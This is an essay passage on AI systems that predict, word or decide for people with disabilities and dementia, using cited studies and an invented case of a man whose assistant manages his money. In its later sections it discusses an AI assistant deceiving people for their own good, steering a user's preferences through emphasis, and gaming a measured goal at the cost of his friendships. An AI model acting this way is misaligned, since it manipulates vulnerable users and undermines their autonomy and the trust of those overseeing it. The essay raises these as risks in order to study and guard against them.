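These participants had severe physical disabilities but few difficulties with thinking or communication. To take part, they needed at least a high school diploma or its equivalent, and they averaged 33.9 out of 35 on a scale of cognitive and communication skills. Shankar and colleagues tested only people who could speak or type, and they warn that errors could multiply for people who depend on more limited forms of AAC. Daniel could not describe what bothered him about the robot, and he would never sit through 153 comparisons. His mother would probably comment for him, and the robot would then adapt to her idea of what he wants.

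## Can an AI speak or decide for someone who cannot?

When Daniel is an adult, an AI system might order his groceries, finish the sentences he starts on his tablet, or predict whether he would agree to an operation. He could send back the wrong cereal or delete a badly worded sentence. But if he were unconscious when doctors needed a decision about the operation, someone else would have to notice a mistake in the prediction.

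### Predicting a patient's choice

Most people never write down which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide, and written instructions often don't cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* Relatives then have to guess, and are wrong about a third of the time.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool called the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how it would work. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in imaginary cases. When a patient could not answer, the tool would estimate the patient's wishes from the answers of similar people.

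*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* recounts critics' objection that such a decision should rest on the patient's own values rather than on what people of the same age, race or income tend to want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would train a language model further on the patient's own records, writings and social media. A doctor could then describe the illness and the options, and the model would predict the patient's answer. Rid and Wendler co-wrote the 2024 paper, and the group defended the idea again in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

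*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that no AI surrogate is in clinical use and explains how one could be unfair. Medical records often leave out what marginalized patients want. Black and Hispanic patients are also less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to restart the patient's heart if it stops. A model trained on those records could learn to treat race as a sign of what someone wants. Forcing it to recommend the order equally often for every group could also be wrong, because the gap may partly reflect real differences in values.

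Ahmad also argues that wrongly withholding resuscitation is worse than wrongly attempting it, because the patient dies in the first case, while the family and doctors can usually reconsider in the second. He would therefore have developers penalize the first error more heavily. If they counted it as ten times worse, the system should recommend against resuscitation only when it was more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure that the patient would refuse. But a patient who dreads being kept alive on machines might want a much lower threshold, so whoever sets the penalty is making a value judgment for her.

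Training on one patient's own data should reduce the problem of group averages, as Ahmad accepts, but it may not remove biases the underlying model already had. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave biased answers to a substantial proportion of questions about end-of-life care. The researchers wrote the questions to provoke bias, so the result doesn't show how often bias would appear in ordinary use.

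A patient's data can also be out of date, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. A model trained on the letters of Ruth, the retired nurse with dementia, would probably predict that she wants to join the study, because she wrote them before she began pulling away from needles.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's co-authors, told the medical publisher Relias Media that "the AI need not be followed blindly" and that relatives and doctors could give its predictions some weight. But an exhausted family may find it hard to overrule a prediction that sounds like their father. Ahmad wants families and clinicians to be able to contest a recommendation and ask people, preferably an ethics committee, to review it.

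### Fifteen people and their stand-ins

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) let people try a stand-in of this kind. They held four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68, six of whom could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Participants told a program called ACPAgent which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live, and said whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

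Participants saw the program's recommendation and its reasons only after answering. They could then correct it and change their stated preferences before the next scenario. The program ran on GPT-4o, with each person's latest answers included in its instructions. This simulated training, but no model was trained.

Participants said they agreed with the program's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent). In nine of those cases, they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, so the program matched people's first answers in only 56 cases (about 75 percent). Based on the published decisions, a rule that gave everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, although nobody could have written that rule before seeing the answers. The program's knowledge of each person therefore added little to its accuracy.

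The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret because the program's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them to give it up. One woman said she did not know how to speak for herself and that the program gave her words for what she was feeling. Another participant complained that it was "just very agreeable." A patient in a coma cannot be persuaded, so agreement after hearing the reasons is a poor measure of how well the program would represent her.

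Participants could also catch the AI's mistakes. One woman noticed that it had recommended CPR after she had refused it. She said her confidence in the AI would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. She would not be able to test it after losing the capacity to decide.

They disagreed about how much authority the program should have. One woman preferred it to relatives who "want you to live no matter what," while a man thought the decision was too painful for a bot to make. Sim and colleagues favor using it as an advocate that presents a person's values and earlier reasoning to the family and doctors. This would preserve people's reasons, the most useful thing the program recorded, without relying on it to get the answer right.

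All 15 participants could explain what mattered to them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, which considers such tools for children, notes that substituted judgment arguably respects patients because they could once decide for themselves. Daniel has never been able to state his values. A language model trained on his tablet taps would still produce an answer, but it would have to base most of it on what other people have written.

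### Finishing someone's sentences

Daniel may have more to gain from help with wording. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can speak more than 150 words a minute, while some AAC users manage about two. Long pauses disrupt conversation and can give listeners a poor impression of the AAC user.

Software that predicts the next letters or word saves some of this time. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) compared a language model with an older statistical method. In one example, a user who made the best possible use of the predictions would need about 13.1 seconds with the language model and 16.0 with the older method. These calculated times leave out the time a real user would spend reading the suggestions. Predicting whole sentences could save much more time, but the software would then choose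 more of the words.

Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who lost his speech as a teenager, tested whether an AI could speak for him. He types on his phone and shows people the screen. For *I, Robot?* (2026), he and his colleagues collected the 19,764 messages he typed in face-to-face conversations over seven months and trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on them. He then used it for three months. It suggested how to continue his sentences as he typed, and he could accept all, part or none of each suggestion.

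He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2 percent. Those messages averaged 41.7 words a minute, compared with 31.4 without suggestions. The speeds varied widely, and he may have accepted suggestions mostly when his message was easy to predict, such as a description of his research. The model was much less useful for urgent or unusual messages. He rejected all 130 suggestions when he was at an airport, late for a flight.

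The model could also sound very much like Weinberg. With other Spanish speakers, it mixed Spanish and English as he does and used Argentine slang. But its training data was more polite than his usual speech. Knowing that the app was storing his words, he avoided swearing and dark jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbor. The team also removed 269 messages that a filter had marked as offensive, partly because he did not trust the model to use such language at the right moment.

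Sometimes the AI revealed too much. It completed a story about his family with details he had mentioned only once or twice, and it brought up his religious background in conversations at work. People reading his screen saw suggestions before he had accepted them and mistook them for his words. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

A company can also change how an AAC user sounds. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), Weinberg and different colleagues describe the synthetic voice he had refined until it sounded Argentine. When the voice company ElevenLabs updated its model, his accent sometimes shifted mid-sentence.

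### Whose message is it?

Weinberg once accepted a model's suggestion, "and later analyzed the themes in the responses," although he had not planned to say it. He felt the sentence still expressed what he meant. This is reasonable, since people who choose a greeting card also adopt someone else's words. He could read, understand and refuse the suggestion, and he refused nearly everything the model offered.

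For someone like Daniel, a test of authorship should therefore check whether he refuses wrong suggestions. The test for facilitated communication, which asks the person about something the helper does not know, is a good start. His teacher could show him a ball in the hallway, then have the tablet suggest "ball" on half the trials and "shoe" on the other half. Suppose he accepts "ball" 90 percent of the time.

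| How often he accepts "shoe" | Chance that a suggestion he accepts is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90% |
| 80% | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53% |

If he accepts "shoe" 80 percent of the time, he is probably saying yes to whatever appears, and his taps on suggestions are little better than a coin toss as evidence of what he means. The teacher should turn the suggestions off and let him find the pictures himself. Passing the test with a ball would not prove that he could reject a wrong sentence about his grandmother, so the teacher would need to repeat the test with harder messages.

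Frisch and colleagues suggest other measures, such as how often users correct the software and whether a message achieves its purpose. Users could also review their own logs and rate how accurate the messages were and how much control they had. Weinberg could do this, but Daniel cannot read a log. If the tablet says "juice," an aide could instead check the message by offering him juice and milk and seeing which he takes.

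Researchers should also test people when they are tired or rushed, because a user who rejects bad suggestions in the morning may accept them by evening. Frisch and colleagues expect that users may accept longer predictions as they tire. In earlier work, Weinberg found that AAC users give up some control over their words to get a joke in on time.

*Transforming Perceptions* (2025) proposes a larger role, in which generative AI would help people with cognitive disabilities understand their own feelings and explain them to others. It is a conceptual review and does not test the idea. Checking such explanations would be much harder than checking the name of a ball. If an assistant reported that Daniel drops to the floor because he is anxious, his teacher would have no separate record of his feelings to compare it with. She could only treat the report as a guess, change something that might be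 making him anxious and watch what he does.

### Who is in charge of the assistant?

Consumer AI agents now send email and make purchases for their users. An agent that does this for someone with dementia needs a rule for whose instructions to follow when the user and the family disagree.

In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed illustrated stories about such agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine people with memory problems, each with a family caregiver. In one story, a man who has wandered off before tries to go out, and an agent locks the front door, then alerts his wife.

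The healthy participants wanted an agent that did only what they told it to. People with memory problems wanted it to take a more active part and speak up for them when they no longer could. One 70-year-old woman thought her legal documents should give it a role in deciding how she would spend her last days. Several caregivers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for what happened. Others were willing to let a capable agent take part in decisions.

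A single agent could hardly satisfy all of them. A woman of 71 worried that it would "rat you out" to your children about your driving, which some children would want it to do. A healthy woman of 80 liked the idea that a machine would be objective, whereas a son might be trying to take away her freedom. But if the son sets up the agent and controls its settings, it may be no more neutral than he is. These people were reacting to stories, and they might feel differently after living with a real agent.

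Some products already give relatives a formal role. For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues studied 45 older people with cognitive impairment who had used health apps, chatbots and similar tools. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. One app told a man to show its advice to his daughter before acting on it. Others sent worrying health readings straight to caregivers. When a man tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required a second person's face first.

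Doctors and relatives valued these checks because a responsible person had to review the software's advice. Many people with mild impairment resented the checks. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," said one man whose app kept telling him to consult his family. A woman said the tools' accessibility features had become barriers because they turned tasks she could do alone into many steps involving other people.

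Complaints became rarer as impairment grew more severe. A caregiver said of one woman, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the design works. People may have adjusted to the restrictions, left the difficult steps to their caregivers, or lost the ability to object. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not interview anyone with severe impairment directly. A company that relied on complaints to find its mistakes would have the same difficulty with the users who most need protection.

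A product could decide who is in charge by age instead of ability, for example by giving parents control of a child's account until the child turns 18. Daniel's mother would then lose control on his 18th birthday even if he could not yet manage purchases. If she kept the account in her own name to avoid this, the assistant would treat her as the user, and Daniel would have no standing to object to what it did. Dividing control by type of decision would suit him better. The assistant could ask his mother to approve large purchases, as a guardian with authority only over money might, and let him choose when he gets his reminders.

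## Which parts of the process would work for AI, and which would not?

Dividing control of an AI assistant by type of decision does not settle who chooses the divisions or what happens when someone disagrees with them. IEP teams deal with both every year. No published work seems to compare IEPs with AI alignment directly, so the comparison here is an untested inference from how IEPs have worked in schools. Two theories of alignment give it some support.

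### Standards for an assistant's role

Tan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI system with standards for its role, not its user's preferences. On their account, a good assistant admits what it doesn't know about the user and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has one best answer. It lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others. The people the system affects should negotiate these standards, and each should get a justification they could not reasonably reject. If they cannot agree, the system could follow norms they would have accepted if they had bargained.

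The best objection comes from disability scholarship. Beaudry points out in *Disability and Contractual Expectations* that theories of this kind picture society as an agreement among people who can bargain, or can at least give and weigh reasons. Someone with a severe intellectual disability may be unable to do either. Under such a theory, other people might still look after her, but only as charity or for as long as it suited them.

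In *Justice through trust*, Francis and Silvers (2005) tried to include disabled people in the agreement by arguing that cooperation depends on trust, and that people show they deserve trust when they keep commitments to someone who cannot reward or punish them. Beaudry replies that business partners only need to predict each other's behavior, while a disabled woman trusts her caregiver to care about her interests. If concern for her is the real reason to protect her, a contract adds little. He is right about someone like Daniel, who could not help negotiate a standard for his tablet. Adults owe Daniel duties that do not depend on any agreement. But Beaudry accepts many of the arguments for including people with milder disabilities, who could take part.

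A negotiation can also go wrong when everyone in it can bargain. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, warn that people with bad values may agree on a bad standard, and that the process would then make that standard seem legitimate. Kazeev and Phan would fix some requirements in advance, including honesty and obeying the law.

### Objectives with gaps in them

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what to do in every possible situation, but nobody can write one because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts. Developers have much the same trouble when they specify a reward, so they should expect gaps and plan for them.

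In one example, developers reward a robot only for moving boxes across a room, and it knocks over a vase that appeared in its path after they set the reward. A human mover whose contract mentioned only the boxes would still walk around the vase. She knows her employer or a court would hold her responsible for breaking it, so she treats taking care as an unwritten term of the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what the people around them would condemn.

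They also note that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, perhaps planning to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party settle what it leaves out. An IEP allows for both, through its annual review and the right to a hearing. Hsin (2025), in *The Special Education Bargain*, argues that this resemblance is deliberate. Congress did not trust schools and could not define an appropriate education, so it borrowed the process of bargaining over a contract and left the terms to parents and schools.

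The weakness of this theory is that a community's norms may be wrong about disabled people. A machine that accurately predicted what people in Pennsylvania would condemn in 1970 might have found that few objected when schools turned disabled children away. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not want developers to build in any one community's values, but a system that learns local norms well will also learn local prejudices. Somebody outside the community has to be able to overrule it, as a judge did in Washington, D.C. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI needs legal institutions of its own. Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described incomplete contracting as underexplored for language models.

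### Leon's money and messages

Leon is an invented example. He is 34, has Down syndrome, rents his own apartment and works at a garden center. An AI assistant on his phone pays his bills, reads his messages aloud and helps him answer them. His sister Carla has to approve any payment over $60. This spring he sent $50 a week for six weeks to a woman he had met in an online game. Carla now wants to lower the limit to $20 and approve every new contact. Leon says it is his money and they are his friends.

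He has no guardian, so the decision is legally his. But Carla opened the account and the company treats her as the customer, so she could make both changes tonight without asking him.

An IEP team would begin with what Leon does now. His baseline might record that in three months he made 212 purchases, all but nine of them under $20, paid his rent on time, and sent $300 in $50 payments to a woman he had never met. Those payments are a narrower problem than "Leon is bad with money." Carla's limit would have caught them, but the woman could have avoided it by asking for $15 at a time, and Leon would need permission to buy boots.

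A goal that fits the baseline better might be: "By October 1, when someone Leon has never met in person asks him for money, he will talk to a person he trusts before he answers, at least nine times out of ten. His support worker will check this with practice messages that Leon has agreed to receive." Leon or Carla could object to any part of this goal without knowing how the assistant works.

Relatives also know things that logs don't record. Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026), in *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, interviewed 16 parents of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who were starting to move toward semi-independent living. One parent's son did his laundry on his own once the parent had marked the right settings on the machine. Leon's sister Carla may know that he agrees to anything when he is in a hurry, which a new support worker wouldn't know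 without being told. But the study did not interview the adult children, and a plan for Leon needs his account as well as Carla's.

The goal could do harm if the company trained the assistant to meet it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research on jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, which is an argument against paying teachers by their students' test scores. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for preventing financial losses, which the company can measure, could make it tedious for Leon to talk to anyone new, and the company has no measure of the friendships he would miss. The company should therefore use the goal to check the assistant but not to train it.

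Leon also has to understand the plan to contest it. Hsin cites research in which parents found IEPs hard to read, including a physician who called his child's plan meaningless. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that a school district does not have to make sure parents fully understand the goals. That rule would defeat the purpose of Leon's plan. Someone should read the plan with him, ask him what would happen if he wanted to buy the boots, and rewrite it if he can't explain.

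### Before anything changes

A school must explain a change before making it. Leon's assistant could likewise tell him a week ahead what Carla proposes, why, and what else she considered. Her reasons should relate to Leon in particular. In a 2020 case that Hsin describes, a 13-year-old at a charter school in Washington, D.C., had not met her goals, and a new evaluation found that she still struggled in mathematics. The school then dropped her mathematics goals and cut her writing instruction by half an hour a week. It could not explain how these changes suited her, and her parents won the case. Carla would have similar trouble explaining why a problem with one woman calls for a limit on everything Leon buys.

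The company will change the assistant much more often than Carla does. A model update could make it question more payments even if no setting changes, and the engineers may not know beforehand how the update will affect Leon. They could find out by running his last 200 payments through both versions. If the old version questioned 12 of them and the new one questions 30, the company should tell him before it updates his phone. This works for payments because the assistant either questions a payment or doesn't. Comparing two versions' summaries of a message from his boss would be much harder.

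While Leon and Carla disagree, a rule like stay-put would keep the limit at $60. In a school, the rule protects services the child is already getting, but here it could let Leon keep losing money he will never get back. The rule would need a narrow exception, as schools have for dangerous situations. The assistant could hold any payment to this one woman for 48 hours and leave the rest of his spending alone.

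Stay-put would also protect a limit that Leon never accepted, since Carla picked the $60 figure herself on the day she opened the account. So starting limits should lapse after a month or two unless he agrees to them. The company may retire the old software, so it can promise to preserve a setting but not everything the assistant used to do.

### An outsider, and somewhere to complain

Miguel Luna Perez's parents believed his report cards because the district that taught him also graded him. Leon would be in a similar position if the company alone reported on how well its assistant served him. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes institutions like auditing firms that would keep testing AI systems for failures. Such a firm might discover that the assistant misses a common type of scam, but it would not learn whether Leon can recognize one himself. To find that out, someone would have to try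 a few examples with him while the assistant is turned off.

Leon has no right to an independent evaluation like the one parents can request from a district, and a few hours with a psychologist could easily cost more than the company earns from him in a year. If the company paid, it might choose an evaluator likely to agree with it. A public body could collect a fee from all providers and hire the evaluators itself. Even then, it would probably have to reserve individual evaluations for disputes about what a person can understand.

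Most disagreements should start with mediation, which is cheaper. A neutral person from a disability organization could call Leon and Carla and suggest leaving the limit at $60 for 30 days, with a new rule about payments to strangers. The figures on school mediation weakly support this approach.

The informal step is weaker for Leon because he has little to fall back on if it fails. A school district negotiates knowing that a parent can go to a hearing officer. *Governance by Design* (2026) compared four frameworks for governing AI and found that only two, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act, deal with adjudication. Both rely on human-rights complaints, which might help a man whom an AI system had cut off from his money entirely but are a poor way to choose between $20 and $60. Positive Alignment calls for continuing dispute resolution because incomplete contracts always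 leave gaps, but somebody would have to build it. Leon's dispute also has a third side, the company, because he and Carla could agree on a setting that it does not offer.

His plan would also be harder to enforce than an IEP. In 2018 Wyoming's supreme court held that an IEP is not a contract, ruling against the grandparents of a kindergartner who broke her leg on an icy playground. They said the school had left her unsupervised when her plan required constant supervision. Federal law still requires schools to carry out IEPs, but Leon would have only a contract, on terms that the company wrote. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to put Tan and colleagues' idea into practice through contracts that cover AI agents, but it has large organizations in mind, which can negotiate terms that Leon would have to accept as written.

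### Limits that expire and authority that grows

An IEP is reviewed every year. Similarly, each of Leon's restrictions could have an end date and lapse unless someone gave reasons to renew it. Reviewers would look at what the assistant had done as well as what Leon had done, so that nobody blamed Leon when the assistant had failed to give a warning.

A year between reviews is too long for software that may change every few months, but if Leon and Carla had to review it monthly, they would soon approve everything without reading it. A reasonable compromise is a review every six months, plus one after any update that changes how the software treats Leon's past payments. Automatic expiry could also remove a protection Leon wants if Carla is ill the week it is due for review. A reminder and a short extension would usually prevent this.

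Schools are a poor model for handing over authority, since in most states all the rights pass to the student on one birthday. An assistant could hand it over in steps. If Leon met his goal for three months, his limit might rise to $100 unless someone objected and gave reasons. The increase should be automatic, since even teachers who measured progress closely rarely raised a student's goal unless a rule required it. Tyshka and colleagues report that most technology for adults with intellectual disabilities reminds and prompts them without adapting as their skills grow, and caregivers often have to change the prompts by hand.

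*Technologies to Support Self-determination for People with Intellectual Disability and ASD* (2025) reports that adults with Down syndrome who used a digital assistant to plan their lives felt more self-determined, worried less and had higher self-esteem. This gives some reason for optimism, although people can feel more in charge of their lives while someone else still controls their accounts.

The bigger problem is that steps make Leon earn a right he already has. A nondisabled man who sends $300 to a stranger keeps full control of his bank account. Gradual increases are fair only for a limit that Leon has agreed to or a court has imposed. He should be able to refuse any other limit.

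### Too many decisions to discuss

An IEP team argues about a small number of goals. Leon's assistant might make 200 decisions a day, such as which message to read to him first, or 73,000 a year. A reviewer who spent a minute on one in every hundred would need about 12 hours to check a year's decisions. If 1 percent of the decisions were bad, the sample would contain about seven bad ones, enough to suggest a pattern. But it would have only a 1 percent chance of including a single disastrous decision. The reviewer should therefore look at every large payment and sample the rest.

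*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests handling ordinary cases with approximations that take little effort, standing in for the agreement people would reach if they had time to negotiate. One simple rule can settle hundreds of decisions. Chang and colleagues found that healthy older adults were uncomfortable with an agent being the first to ask their friends to repay money. Leon could adopt the rule that his assistant never writes to his friends about money without asking him.

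Rules like this are adequate for most small decisions, provided Leon can overrule them. They don't deal with effects that build up. It hardly matters if the assistant reads Carla's message first one day, but if it does so every day for a year, Leon may talk to other people less.

### An assistant that can change his mind

In October Leon might say he is happy with a $20 limit. He may have thought it over, or the assistant may have sounded worried every time he spent money. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, developers who aim only to satisfy the preferences people express cannot tell these cases apart. Parents and teachers influence children too, but an IEP meeting includes several adults who may disagree. The assistant talks to Leon all day with no one else present.

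Kazeev and Phan explain that a system graded on results could learn to deceive people for their own good, since exaggerated confidence in a treatment helps patients stick to it. They would forbid false statements whatever the benefit, so the assistant couldn't tell Leon that a concert had sold out when it hadn't. But they would still let it choose what to emphasize, as an honest doctor does, and that may be enough to steer him.

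An outsider could ask Leon about the limit while his phone is in another room, and offer him the options in both orders. This would detect pressure in the moment, but if the assistant had gradually changed his mind over a year, he would give the same answer with or without the phone nearby. The company could also randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant and compare what they come to want. That would measure how the versions differ in their average influence, but it wouldn't show whether Leon had learned something or been manipulated.

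No procedure in special education solves this, and none of the replies is adequate. A partial precaution is to bar the assistant from discussing its own limits and permissions with him, and to leave those discussions to people.

### Budgets and profits

Schools also have a conflict of interest, because they help decide what a child needs and have money at stake in the decision. Hsin cites scholars who found that districts often put their finances first when they negotiate a child's placement. Leon's company would also help decide what he needs, but it would have a different temptation, since it might earn more if he talked to the assistant longer or bought things through it.

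But a school district is a public body that cannot drop a student because he costs too much, while a company can raise its prices or close the service. Unlike a schoolchild, Leon can switch to a competitor, although the new assistant would know nothing about him unless he could take his records with him.

The best reply is a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee owes. Hsin notes that Congress could have built special education on such duties instead of on bargaining, and Beaudry wants them to exist alongside contracts. A duty of loyalty could forbid the company to take commissions on anything Leon buys, and an auditor could check its accounts for them. It would be much harder to prove that the company had made the assistant a little too charming. One audit could at least protect many customers, much as a single lawsuit exposed the budget formula that Idaho had applied to thousands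 of people.

### Who has the time and money to object?

The legal scholar Daniela Caruso imagines a family too exhausted or too poor to negotiate that signs whatever IEP the district offers. Hsin thinks such families are common. He adds that Gallagher, who proposed a "special education contract" half a century ago, thought a lawyer or child advocate would have to join the parents in the negotiation. The law lets parents bring a lawyer or advocate but does not provide one.

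Leon is even less likely than Carla to have a lawyer. Protections that work without a complaint, such as end dates, advance notice and random checks, would help him most. They reduce the advantage of money but don't remove it. If Carla argues that he cannot understand a scam, he needs someone to help him answer her, and without public funding he will have to know someone who will do it for free.

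All of this also takes time. If Carla visits on Sundays, the plan, notices and reviews could turn her visits into meetings. The assistant could write the records, but then it would be reporting on its own work. It would be better to limit the formal process to large payments and the privacy of Leon's messages, and handle everything else in ordinary conversation. This would only partly help, because after each mishap somebody will want the formal process to cover something else. The paperwork may also miss what Leon needs. For example, he may have sent the woman $50 a week because she talked to him every evening.
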